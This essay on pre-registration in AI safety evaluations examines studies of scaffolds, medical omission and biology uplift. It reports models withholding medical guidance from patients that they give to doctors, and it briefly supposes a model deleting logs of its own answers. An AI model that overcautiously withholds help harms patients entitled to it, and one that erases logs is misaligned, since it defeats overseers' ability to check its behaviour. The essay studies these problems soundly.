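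The effect of adding a model is easy to check, since anyone can repeat the analysis without it. Gringras added Mistral before unblinding and reports that the five registered models lead to identical conclusions. Averaging the March results for those five gives −7.5 points for map-reduce, −0.3 for ReAct and 0.0 for the multi-agent scaffold. With Mistral included, the figures are −7.3, −0.7 and −0.6. The conclusion about map-reduce holds, and the effects of the other two scaffolds still look negligible. But Mistral accounts for nearly two thirds of the small ReAct effect, and a difference of 0.3 points would probably not have been statistically significant.

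The wrong token limit could have made the scaffolds look worse if it cut off their answers, because the analysis counts unreadable answers as unsafe. On the multiple-choice items, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's answers were unreadable with map-reduce, compared with 0.3% without a scaffold. Excluding unreadable answers reduces the model's loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points. It is unknown how much of that difference the token limit caused, but a rerun at 2,048 tokens would show this.

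### A second phase that was not confirmatory

Gringras also registered a second phase to test whether the wording of a scaffold's instructions affects safety when the number of calls is fixed. Three of its conditions used chains of four calls, with increasingly forceful instructions to check answers for bias or misconceptions. With the most forceful bias check, accuracy on BBQ fell in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral). The matching check for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

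The March version describes this phase as a confirmatory trial on a sample that didn't overlap with the first, but according to the October version, all 600 items were already in the main data set. The analysis also kept failed requests and unreadable answers, which the protocol excluded, and didn't apply the registered tests. Gringras now calls the results descriptive.

The pattern is still fairly convincing because it has the same direction in six models on both benchmarks. But the missing tests leave unsettled the claim that a chain with minimal instructions makes no difference. The protocol set a margin of ±3 points for that chain, and GPT-5.2 lost 3.4 points on BBQ with it, so the point estimate for that model is outside the margin. The registered analysis might still have shown equivalence across all six models, but nobody has reported it.

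### How the claims changed between March and October

The two versions agree on the main result and differ on much of the rest.

| | 12 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored responses | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Multi-agent scaffold | −0.6 points (p = 0.066) | −0.8 points (p = 0.017) |
| Effect of scaffolds on sycophancy | All three improve it, by 2.1 to 2.5 points | Only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect |
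| Tools in the ReAct scaffold | None, listed as a deviation | The three tools named in the registration |
| Gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Format experiment | Presented as part of the pre-registered work | Exploratory |
| Second phase | Confirmatory, with new items | Descriptive, with reused items |
| Reliability coefficient | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

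Most of the missing responses are 2,000 answers to the sycophancy items that Gringras removed because they were labeled as Gemini 3 Pro's but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The multi-agent result became statistically significant between the March and October versions, but it stayed inside the equivalence margin in both, so a reader who relied on the margin would have drawn the same conclusion from either version.

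The reliability coefficient estimates how consistently an average safety score would rank the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds were different. A value of 0 means the ranking is uninformative, and 1 means it would stay the same. In the March version, Gringras concluded from a coefficient of 0.000 that composite safety scores are "statistically incoherent". The October estimate is higher because Gringras left out Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results. On the data before the exclusions, the coefficient is still 0.00, and without the sycophancy benchmark it is 0.58. An estimate that changes this much when one model or benchmark is removed is not much use. The March interval already reached 0.752, so the claim of incoherence was never justified. Gringras now concludes that the data cannot show whether a composite score would be reliable.

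The format experiment changed the most. Gringras added it after seeing the loss under map-reduce, to test whether the loss came from turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Five models answered 220 items in both formats, directly and through map-reduce, for 4,400 responses. In March, the main finding was that map-reduce had almost no effect when the format stayed the same. Gringras took this to mean that the change of format caused most of the original loss.

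But the map-reduce scaffold in this experiment didn't split the questions. Each call received the whole question, so the experiment couldn't show what splitting does. Gringras points this out in the October version and no longer uses the experiment to explain the original loss. Gringras also warns that multiple-choice and open-ended answers had different scorers, so some of the gap between formats may come from the scoring. The March version reported 18 "pre-specified" checks of the experiment with no failures. Gringras now writes that no independent timestamp shows that the criteria for the scoring audit were set beforehand, and that an AI agent based on Opus 4.6 carried out several of the checks without blinding.

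A separate test still supports part of the explanation. When Gringras restored the answer options to every call, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost on 200 items, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Losing the options is therefore probably one cause of the decline, but not the only one.

Publishing corrections like these is good practice, and most of them required saved records. But anyone who cited the March version would have repeated several claims that its author no longer makes.

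### Empty answers and pilot scores in IatroBench

*IatroBench*, the other registered study by Gringras, measures the harm models do by leaving out medical information. It has 60 clinical scenarios and 3,600 responses from six models. Forty-four scenarios form 22 pairs, in which the same case comes once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one pair, the user has ten days of a tranquilliser left and needs a schedule for reducing the dose safely. Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded responses and gave the doctor one in all five.

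The study scores omissions from 0 (none that matter) to 4 (a complete failure to help). A model's gap is its score with patients minus its score with doctors, so a positive gap means it withholds more from patients. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions and for none of the patients'. Of its 86 empty outputs, 85 had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The registration excluded empty outputs, and other ways of handling them lead to different counts.

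| Treatment of the empty outputs | Gap for GPT-5.2 | Models with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as 4 | Negative | 5 of 6 |
| Exclude them, as registered | +0.41, from 17 pairs | 6 of 6 |
| Leave GPT-5.2 out entirely | None | 5 of 5 |

The abstract uses the last option. All three support the claim that models tend to withhold more from patients, and the registered rule would have made the result look slightly stronger, so Gringras gained nothing by departing from it. The registered rule also has a weakness, since it leaves only the doctors' questions that GPT-5.2 answered within the limit. Rerunning the empty cases with a higher limit would have been better than any of the three.

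The use of pilot scores, which Gringras reports as a deviation, is more serious. Gringras registered that the main analysis would contain no pilot data, but 540 of its 785 detailed scores (69%) come from a pilot. The pilots also helped to select the scenarios. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if it triggered caution in at least four models, so pilot scores could overstate how much models withhold. The average gap was 0.38 according to these scores and 0.22 (0.10 to 0.36) according to a second LLM judge. For the 245 scores from the main run, only the omission scores survive, so other researchers can't reproduce several of the further analyses.

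One registered hypothesis was that the gap would grow with the amount of safety training. The correlation was 0.10 across five models, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship. Gringras reports the hypothesis as unsupported and the test as underpowered.

### Reporting findings that nobody planned

Some of an experiment's most useful results are unexpected. If the evaluator finds that all 30 additional unsafe answers concern cyberattacks, she should report this pattern, label it exploratory wherever it appears, including in the abstract, and state how many topics she compared. She should also describe the experiment that would test the pattern.

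Gringras follows most of this advice in reporting one such finding. When map-reduce split the sycophancy questions, the parts sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. The models agreed with the user 74.6% of the time when the parts repeated these details and 60.3% when they didn't. Gringras calls the analysis exploratory and doesn't claim that the repetition caused the agreement. Models that repeated these details more often also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across five models. The reported p-value of 0.037 relies on an approximation for large samples. The exact p-value is 0.083, because 10 of the 120 possible orderings of five models give a correlation at least this strong in either direction.

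An unexpected finding can also come from a bug. Gringras found a 48-point difference on questions of factual recall between two software packages for building agents. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter as the answer, and it had counted the "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" as an option. Fixing the bug reduced the difference to 15 points. In the same tests, the software left the answer options out of the prompt for the bias questions, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers, and believes both results would have convinced anyone who had not done so.

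### One trial and two possible headlines

The choice of which result to put first in a summary can matter as much as how the paper labels that result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

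The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (p = 0.759).

With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Given 5 completions in the internet group, the group with access to language models would have needed 13 for a significant result. If that access had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase less than 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the rate would have had to more than triple.

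In an analysis added after the fact, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. The team chose the model by testing how well several candidates predicted data not used to fit them, and the other candidates gave similar pooled estimates. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a convenient choice of model, but the analysis remains exploratory.

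A journalist could write either of these summaries from the same paper.

| Leading with | Summary |
|---|---|
| The registered outcome | Language models did not help beginners complete the steps for making a virus |
| The later estimate | Language models made beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus |

The first summary presents a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, even though the interval for the registered outcome includes more than a doubling. The second presents an uncertain estimate as a finding and omits that the interval includes a 26% reduction. A fair summary would begin with the registered outcome, add that it was too rare to reveal a moderate effect, and then give the later estimate with its interval. The abstract by Hong and colleagues does most of this, reporting the primary outcome first and labeling the later analysis post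 hoc, but it gives no interval for the primary outcome.

Someone could pick out other results from the trial as evidence of a benefit. People with language models succeeded at cell culture more often than those without (68.8% vs. 55.3%, p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant before correction for multiple tests (79.7% vs. 62.5%, p = 0.025). But this was one of four tasks tested separately, and Holm's procedure would have required a p-value below 0.0125. People with language models also got further in the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. This is perhaps the best hint of a real benefit, though the steps are not independent, because reaching a later step requires passing the earlier ones.

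### A checklist for reading a registered paper

1. **Find the registered primary outcome.** Compare it with the first result in the abstract, and look for its interval as well as its p-value.
2. **Check that the paper measured what it registered.** A new set of items, a new scorer or a new rule for empty answers can change the estimand, even if the hypothesis keeps its wording.
3. **Count the hypotheses.** Every hypothesis in the registration should have a result in the paper, including the ones that failed.
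4. **For each deviation, look for what the researchers had already seen.** "During data collection" is not precise enough.
5. **Look for the registered analysis next to the new one.** If it is missing, work out which conclusions could depend on it.
6. **Check which experiments the registration covers.** A paper may call itself pre-registered when only one of its experiments was, or when a "new" sample contains old items.
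7. **Ask what size of effect the study could have missed.** A registered null result from a small study may be compatible with a large effect.
8. **Read the latest version.** If it differs from the one that others cite, check whether the claim they cite is still there.

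## Weighing a fixed plan against flexible analysis

### What a fixed plan costs

A complete plan takes work because the evaluator has to settle every prompt, scoring rule and exclusion before she knows which of them will matter. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of changing models' behaviour by altering their internal activity, went much further. The researchers committed a dated registration before every paid experiment and wrote down in advance what each possible result would mean. Software then checked whether the paper covered the registered verdicts, procedures and limitations. Two of the registered rules led to verdicts the researchers would have preferred to avoid, one of which stopped their work on a predictor. A plan that can hold researchers to unwelcome results is worth having, but few teams will do this much work for an experiment that takes an afternoon.

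Testing an unexpected finding requires new material. At one cent per answer, running 1,500 new scenarios in both conditions costs the evaluator $30, but writing them takes her 75 hours if she can write 20 good ones an hour.

An evaluator who pre-registers may also commit herself to a poor analysis. Vaccaro accepts that researchers who keep to their plans will sometimes have to report analyses they no longer think are the best, but thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. The evaluator can usually report a better analysis next to the registered one. That doesn't help if her plan produced the wrong data, such as one answer per scenario when the company needed to know about the worst of fifty answers.

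A strict screen can also delay an answer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a plan to test whether a model's internal handling of an operation carries over between sets of symbols with the same structure. The preliminary results did not pass a strict behavioural screen, so the researchers stopped before the planned blinded test and left the causal question to a later stage. This kept them from interpreting an experiment on a model that perhaps couldn't do the task, but a looser threshold might have given them an answer sooner.

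An evaluator who follows a plan too literally can be slow to respond to surprising behaviour. Suppose that halfway through the confirmatory run, the model uses the scaffold's tools to delete the logs of its own answers. Her plan doesn't mention this. She should tell the developer the same day and start investigating, even if that ruins the run. Registration limits what she may call confirmed, but it is no reason to delay a warning.

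Finally, even a perfectly executed plan gives a result for only one specification. Suppose the scaffold's effect varies across reasonable prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If she runs 1,500 scenarios with one wording, she can estimate that wording's effect with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error rises to 3.1 points (√(3² + 0.9²)) if she uses that result to estimate the average effect across reasonable wordings. Dividing the same 1,500 scenarios among ten wordings reduces it to 1.3 points (√(3²/10 + 0.9²)).

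This kind of variation is common in other fields. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues that pooled 19 studies of such variation in the social sciences. Differences in experimental design changed the results about as much as differences in statistical analysis did, and more than differences in the population studied.

### Other ways to control the same errors

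| Method | Error it controls | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Choosing an analysis because of its result | Flaws in the plan, and a narrow result |
| Multiverse analysis | Presenting one arbitrary specification as if it were the only one | A biased menu of specifications, and faults that all of them share |
| Held-out data | Mistaking a chance pattern in the explored data for a real one | Faults in both parts of the data, and repeated use of the held-out part |
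| Blinded analysis | Steering the analysis towards a wanted result | Choices made before the blinding, and clues that give away the condition |
| Independent replication | Chance, and errors peculiar to one team or its software | Faults in materials that both teams use |

The evaluator could explore freely on half of her 1,500 scenarios and hold out the other half to test what she finds. Testing on only half the scenarios would lower her chance of detecting a 3-point rise from 92% to 66%, but she could avoid that loss by writing new scenarios for the test. Either way, she can use the test scenarios only once, because if she goes back to them after every failed analysis, they become part of the exploration.

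In a blinded analysis, a script hides which answer came from which condition until the researcher has settled on a method. For each scenario, the script could swap the two condition labels with probability one half. In the invented results, she would still see 750 refusals among the 3,000 answers and have to decide how to treat them. But she couldn't see that 600 of them came from the condition without the scaffold, so she wouldn't know that keeping refusals gives a rise of 2.0 points and excluding them gives a fall of 1.1.

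Blinding also keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, however many analyses she considers. If the scaffold has no effect, the true labels are like another round of coin tosses. Any valid test she chooses while blinded therefore has the usual 5% chance of giving a significant result when she restores the true labels.

Blind scoring works only if the answers don't reveal their condition. An answer from a scaffold may mention "the previous step", for example. In the study of six models, Gringras removed such traces before an LLM judge scored the refusal tests, which made up 19.3% of the responses. The other 80.7% needed no judge because a program compared the chosen option with the answer key. This protects the scoring from bias, but a researcher who sees the scores with their condition labels can still choose an analysis to suit the results.

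Gringras built the same study's test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. When Opus's answers are left out, the loss of safety under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Leaving out Opus's answers doesn't undo its influence on the prompts and parsers, though. Gringras therefore wants an independent team to replicate the study with software developed using another model. Simply rerunning the published code would repeat any mistakes in it.

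### Two specification curves that disagree

A specification curve shows the results of all specifications, sorted by size, and marks which choices produced each one. Gringras computed two curves from the scaffold data. The primary curve combines three sets of benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, without the refusal tests), three sets of models (all six, without DeepSeek, without Opus) and two treatments of unreadable answers (counted as unsafe or excluded). The exploratory curve varies nine choices.

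| | Primary curve | Exploratory curve |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 18 | 384, of which 256 include map-reduce |
| Models | Six, or five of them | Five |
| Map-reduce, significant harm | 18 of 18 | 233 of 256 |
| Map-reduce, median odds ratio | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Multi-agent scaffold | Significant in 15 of 18 | Significant gain in 74.2% |

An odds ratio of 0.62 means the odds of a safe answer (safe answers divided by unsafe ones) were 38% lower with the scaffold. The harm from map-reduce appears in nearly every specification. Its odds ratio stays between 0.51 and 0.73 in the primary curve and is below 1 in 249 of the 256 exploratory specifications.

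The results for the multi-agent scaffold conflict. The primary estimate is a 0.8-point loss in safety, and the 15 significant results in the primary curve also appear to be losses, judging by the figures for single models and benchmarks. But about three quarters of the exploratory specifications show a significant gain.

The mix of benchmarks may be part of the explanation, because most of the multi-agent scaffold's losses were on the bias questions. Without them, the same data show a gain of about 2.3 points. All 18 primary specifications include the bias questions, so the primary curve could not have shown this. The choice of models also matters. GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points with this scaffold, so the scaffold will look better on a set of five models that leaves out either of them.

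The disagreement shows that the sign of a small average effect depends on choices that a reasonable researcher could make either way. This study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that multi-agent scaffolds make models slightly less safe in general, or slightly safer. The 74.2% is not the probability that the scaffold helps, because the specifications all reuse the same answers and their proportions depend on which specifications are included. Suppose a curve has one specification with the bias questions, which shows a loss, and one without them, which shows a gain. Adding two variants of the second that also show a gain raises the share showing a gain from 50% to 75% without any new data.

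The percentage also isn't a reason to reject the primary estimate, because it measures how often results were significant and not how large the effects were. The primary estimate addresses the registered question and benchmarks, and it is equivalent to zero within the registered margin of 2 points.

Both curves are smaller than the one in the registration, which listed 29 analytic choices and planned about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Even a full crossing of nine choices with two options each would give 512 specifications instead of 384. A specification curve also can't expose an error that all its specifications share. Gringras notes that the curve didn't detect the bug that counted the word "I" as an answer option in a side experiment.

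### Registering a multiverse

Researchers can p-hack a multiverse analysis like any other if they choose which specifications to include after seeing the results. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, and reporting all of the results. In her example, a study that commits to three models and reports all three gives much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that "worked".

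The scaffold evaluator's entry could look like this:

> We will test 10 wordings of the scaffold's prompts on all 1,500 scenarios. Two judges will score every answer, and we will apply two rules for unreadable verdicts, which makes 40 specifications. The primary result is the unweighted average of the 40 differences, with a 95% interval that allows for variation between scenarios and between wordings. We will publish all 40 results and test the worst wording again on 500 new scenarios.

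One direct answer and ten scaffolded answers per scenario make 16,500 answers, which cost $165 at one cent each. She needs the second test because the worst of ten measured results usually looks worse than it is.

The average makes sense only if all the specifications estimate the same quantity. Maziarz's paper uses Del Giudice and Gangestad's term "principled equivalence" for this, meaning that theory and practice give no reason to prefer one option. Two equally accurate judges could meet that standard. Keeping refusals and excluding them do not meet it, because these rules define different estimands, and the average of +2.0 and −1.1 is not an estimate of either one.

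She also needs a test for the curve as a whole, because the 40 results overlap and so aren't independent evidence. A script can randomly reassign the condition labels within each scenario, recompute all 40 results, and repeat this 500 times. If only 4 of the 500 shuffled curves contain as many significant results as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. The registration for the scaffold study specified 500 such permutations. Gringras cautions that the published counts of significant results are not such a test.

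### Evidence from other sciences

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported the hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, but even among those that didn't, only about half supported the hypothesis.

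A 96% success rate in ordinary journals is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% of the studies would succeed. Some null results must be missing from these journals, or researchers must have turned them into positive ones. It is unclear how much of the gap between ordinary papers and Registered Reports is due to registration, because with Registered Reports, reviewers also assess the plan and journals guarantee publication. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

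The evidence for ordinary registration is weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for registration with 193 related unregistered studies. They expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The registered studies did include a power analysis more often and typically had larger samples.

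*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports the opposite for effect sizes. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 in 89 registered studies and 0.36 in studies without registration. The comparison didn't match studies by topic, so some of the gap may come from differences in topic. Among the registered studies, the mean effect was 0.18 in the 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 in the other 73, a difference that could well be due to chance. Vaccaro writes that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which fits some of this research but not the matched comparison.

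All of these are correlations. Researchers who register may be more careful in other ways, or may have larger budgets. They may also pick hypotheses that are less likely to be true. Some comparisons rule out one of these explanations:

- **The same questions.** Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses of psychological effects with registered replications of the same effects by many laboratories. According to Maziarz, the meta-analyses found significantly larger effects in 12 of 15 cases. The choice of hypothesis can't explain this, though the replications also had larger samples and no pressure to find an effect.
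- **A field with probably nothing to find.** Wiseman and Watt report that early registered papers in parapsychology contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles. If psychic powers don't exist, every significant result is an error or a false positive, so the registered papers had fewer of them. More careful researchers may still have been the ones who registered.
- **Before and after a rule.** Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials with public funding in the United States. Of those published before 2000, when registration became mandatory, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to improve on.

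### Plans that researchers don't follow

Registration can't do much if researchers ignore their plans, and several audits that Maziarz summarises suggest that many do. In one, about half of the registered psychology studies did not report at least one planned hypothesis. Another, covering 300 papers, found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers often deviated from them without disclosing it. In a third, only 1 of 27 studies reported all its deviations.

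Lakens concludes that it is too early to test whether registration reduces bias, because so many plans are vague and so many deviations go unreported. He may be right about the best possible plans, but he is asking about the effect of registration done properly, whereas van den Akker's team measured its effect as researchers practise it. A conference considering a registration requirement needs to know the effect in practice, since its authors will write the same vague plans as everyone else.

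Evidence from economics suggests that the level of detail in a pre-registration matters. Brodeur and colleagues analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs of p-hacking, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed less of it.

The best-known attempt to show that rigorous methods produce reliable findings ended in a retraction. In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had used registration, large samples and open materials to discover and then replicate 16 effects, and they reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. The article stated that the team had registered its analyses, but it had not registered those supporting the title's claim. The journal retracted the article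 in September 2024, citing this and the selection of outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction is not evidence against registration, since the problem was a missing registration. Even without that problem, the study could not have shown that registration works, because it had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods.

No one seems to have compared registered and unregistered studies in AI safety, and doing so would be difficult because so few registered studies exist. Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Some of the available evidence is about single mechanisms. For example, the next-model protocol blocked about three quarters of hacks on two tasks where there was no real effect. The rest consists of cases in which a registered rule changed one paper's conclusions.

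An experiment to test whether pre-registration reduces false positives would be cheap, at least with AI agents as the researchers. Every agent would get the same data, which contain no real effect, and a random half would have to register an analysis before seeing them. If 30% of the unregistered agents and 10% of the registered ones reported an effect, 62 agents per group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. People might respond differently to a registration requirement, so the result would apply most directly to research done by agents.

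### Cheap runs, weak theories and competing teams

Some critics think registration is pointless for cheap experiments, even when researchers follow their plans. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that it makes sense when experiments are expensive, but that for a run that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because cost used to limit how much researchers could search for a result.

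A stronger version of Horton's argument is that if a run costs a dollar, anyone who doubts the result can repeat it with other prompts and settings, so the field can correct itself without registries. Vaccaro answers that reviewers with deadlines rarely do this, and that only the original researchers know what they tried. In safety experiments, outsiders may also lack access to the unreleased model or the dangerous scenarios, and a company may act on the result before anyone has repeated it.

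Szollosi and colleagues object that registration can't repair a weak theory. As Maziarz relays their view, a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, so researchers should spend their effort on better predictions. The scaffold hypothesis illustrates the problem, because "unsafe answers will rise" would fit many explanations. A theory that the scaffold hides harmful intent by splitting requests would predict, more specifically, that the rise should appear only for requests whose pieces look harmless and should disappear if every step also receives the full request.

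Pre-registering a vague prediction doesn't improve it, but a precise prediction from a good theory still needs a plan, because researchers can p-hack the test. Some safety experiments also aren't meant to test a theory. A company deciding whether to release a model, for example, needs a trustworthy estimate of one quantity, even if nobody can explain it yet.

Maziarz argues that even perfect plans would leave the literature full of contradictions. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices in design and analysis. Researchers who know their field can therefore register the design most likely to produce a new result, which he calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug company might register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Each study would be honest and its p-value correct, but the field as a whole would be searching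 for publishable results.

This is a serious risk in AI safety when the developer has a commercial interest in the result. A developer that has learned from years of internal tests which prompts rarely cause trouble could register exactly those prompts and report a clean result. Disclosing pilot runs would help only if the developer counted all its earlier testing as pilot runs. It would be better to let someone without a stake in the result choose the scenarios, or to register a multiverse analysis so wide that no single choice matters much. Maziarz also recommends multiverse methods, and suggests focusing on effects large enough to survive changes in design. Safety evaluators can't always limit themselves to large effects, because a small rise in dangerous answers can matter if millions of people use the model. Maziarz cites good evidence that results are fragile, but his conclusion is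 less well supported, because it is unknown how often researchers exploit this fragility when they write their plans.

### Whether readers can judge the severity of a test

Lakens gives what is probably the best justification for registration, which is that it lets other people judge how severe a test was. The plan lets readers see how easily the study could have contradicted its author's hypothesis. On this view, registration alone doesn't determine whether a study is good.

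The idea of severity comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed, or passed less well, had it been false. If a researcher registers three tests and reports only the significant one, that test is less severe than it looks. Readers can find the two missing tests in the registered plan.

The psychologist Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, raises two objections. Supporters of registration often appeal to Karl Popper, but Popper measured severity differently:

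severity = p(e | h and b) / p(e | b)

Evidence is a severe test of a hypothesis if, given the background knowledge, it is much more probable with the hypothesis than without it. This definition doesn't depend on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or what else she tried. According to Rubin, other scientists can check the published argument for themselves, so they don't need her preregistered plan.

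He is right when the unreported tests concern other hypotheses. An unreported test about fraud doesn't weaken a result about cyberattacks. Unreported tests do matter when they concern the same hypothesis, as with the evaluator who had twelve ways to test whether her model deceives people. Suppose background knowledge predicts no effect, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If e is "the test was significant", the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. If e is "at least one of twelve independent tests was significant", the ratio is about 1.00/0.46, a little more than 2. To use Popper's formula, readers need to know which description is true, which requires knowing the history of her testing.

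The second objection concerns deviations from the plan. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups have equal variance, and plans to switch to Welch's t-test if the data unexpectedly violate that assumption. Rubin points out that this is a forking path, because she would use both tests over many repetitions of the experiment. Other samples might call for other changes, and since nobody can list them all, nobody can calculate the error rate. He concludes that a plan which allows such deviations makes a test's severity no more transparent than having no plan.

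Lakens wants readers to consider which other analyses were defensible and what results they give. Rubin replies that this ignores the analyses that other samples would have required. Rubin is right that the exact error rate is then unknown, but the increase can still be small. For example, Student's and Welch's t-tests usually agree, so switching between them raises the error rate much less than switching between two independent tests would.

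His conclusion is also too broad. If the scaffold evaluator drops her 60 empty scenarios before seeing any difference between the conditions, her false-positive rate stays at 5%, for the same reason as in a blinded analysis. If she has already seen the difference, she can still run the registered test and base her confirmatory claim on that. Readers of an unregistered study can't tell these cases apart. The objection does hold for studies that replace the registered analysis after the results are in and never report the original, and the audits suggest that these are common.

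### What to register, what to explore and what to do in sequence

Pre-registration is most useful when someone will act on the result and a defensible change in the method could reverse it. It has little use while the researcher is still finding out what the model does.

Exploring first and then registering studies to test the leads saves work. Suppose an evaluator has 20 suspicions about a new model, and 2 of them are correct. If she registers a study for each, with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, she can expect 1.8 true findings and 0.9 false ones. Now suppose she first explores quickly and carelessly, picking up 80% of the correct suspicions and 30% of the wrong ones. This leaves about 7 leads, of which 23% are real. If she then registers a study for each lead and uses new scenarios, she can expect 1.4 true findings and 0.3 false ones. She has run 7 registered studies instead of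 20, and 84% of her findings are true instead of 67%. However, she is somewhat more likely to miss a real problem, so she should explore more thoroughly where a miss would be dangerous.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A test that decides whether a company releases a model | Register the estimand, the decision rule and the action that follows |
| A claim in which the researcher has a stake | Register it, and have someone else write the scenarios |
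| A claim about scaffolds or prompts in general | Register a multiverse, with its menu and the rule for combining results |
| First tests of a new model | Explore, keep complete logs and label the results exploratory |
| An alarming transcript | Warn the developer, then explore |
| A new judge or set of scenarios | In sequence: validate it, freeze it, then register the study that uses it |
| A surprising pattern in old data | In sequence: describe it exactly, register a test, then run new scenarios |

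An evaluator with only an hour to write her plan should use it to specify the primary estimand, the scorer, the decision rule, and how she will treat refusals and empty answers. The choice of scorer or the treatment of refusals determined some of the findings of Moon, Gringras, and Li and colleagues.
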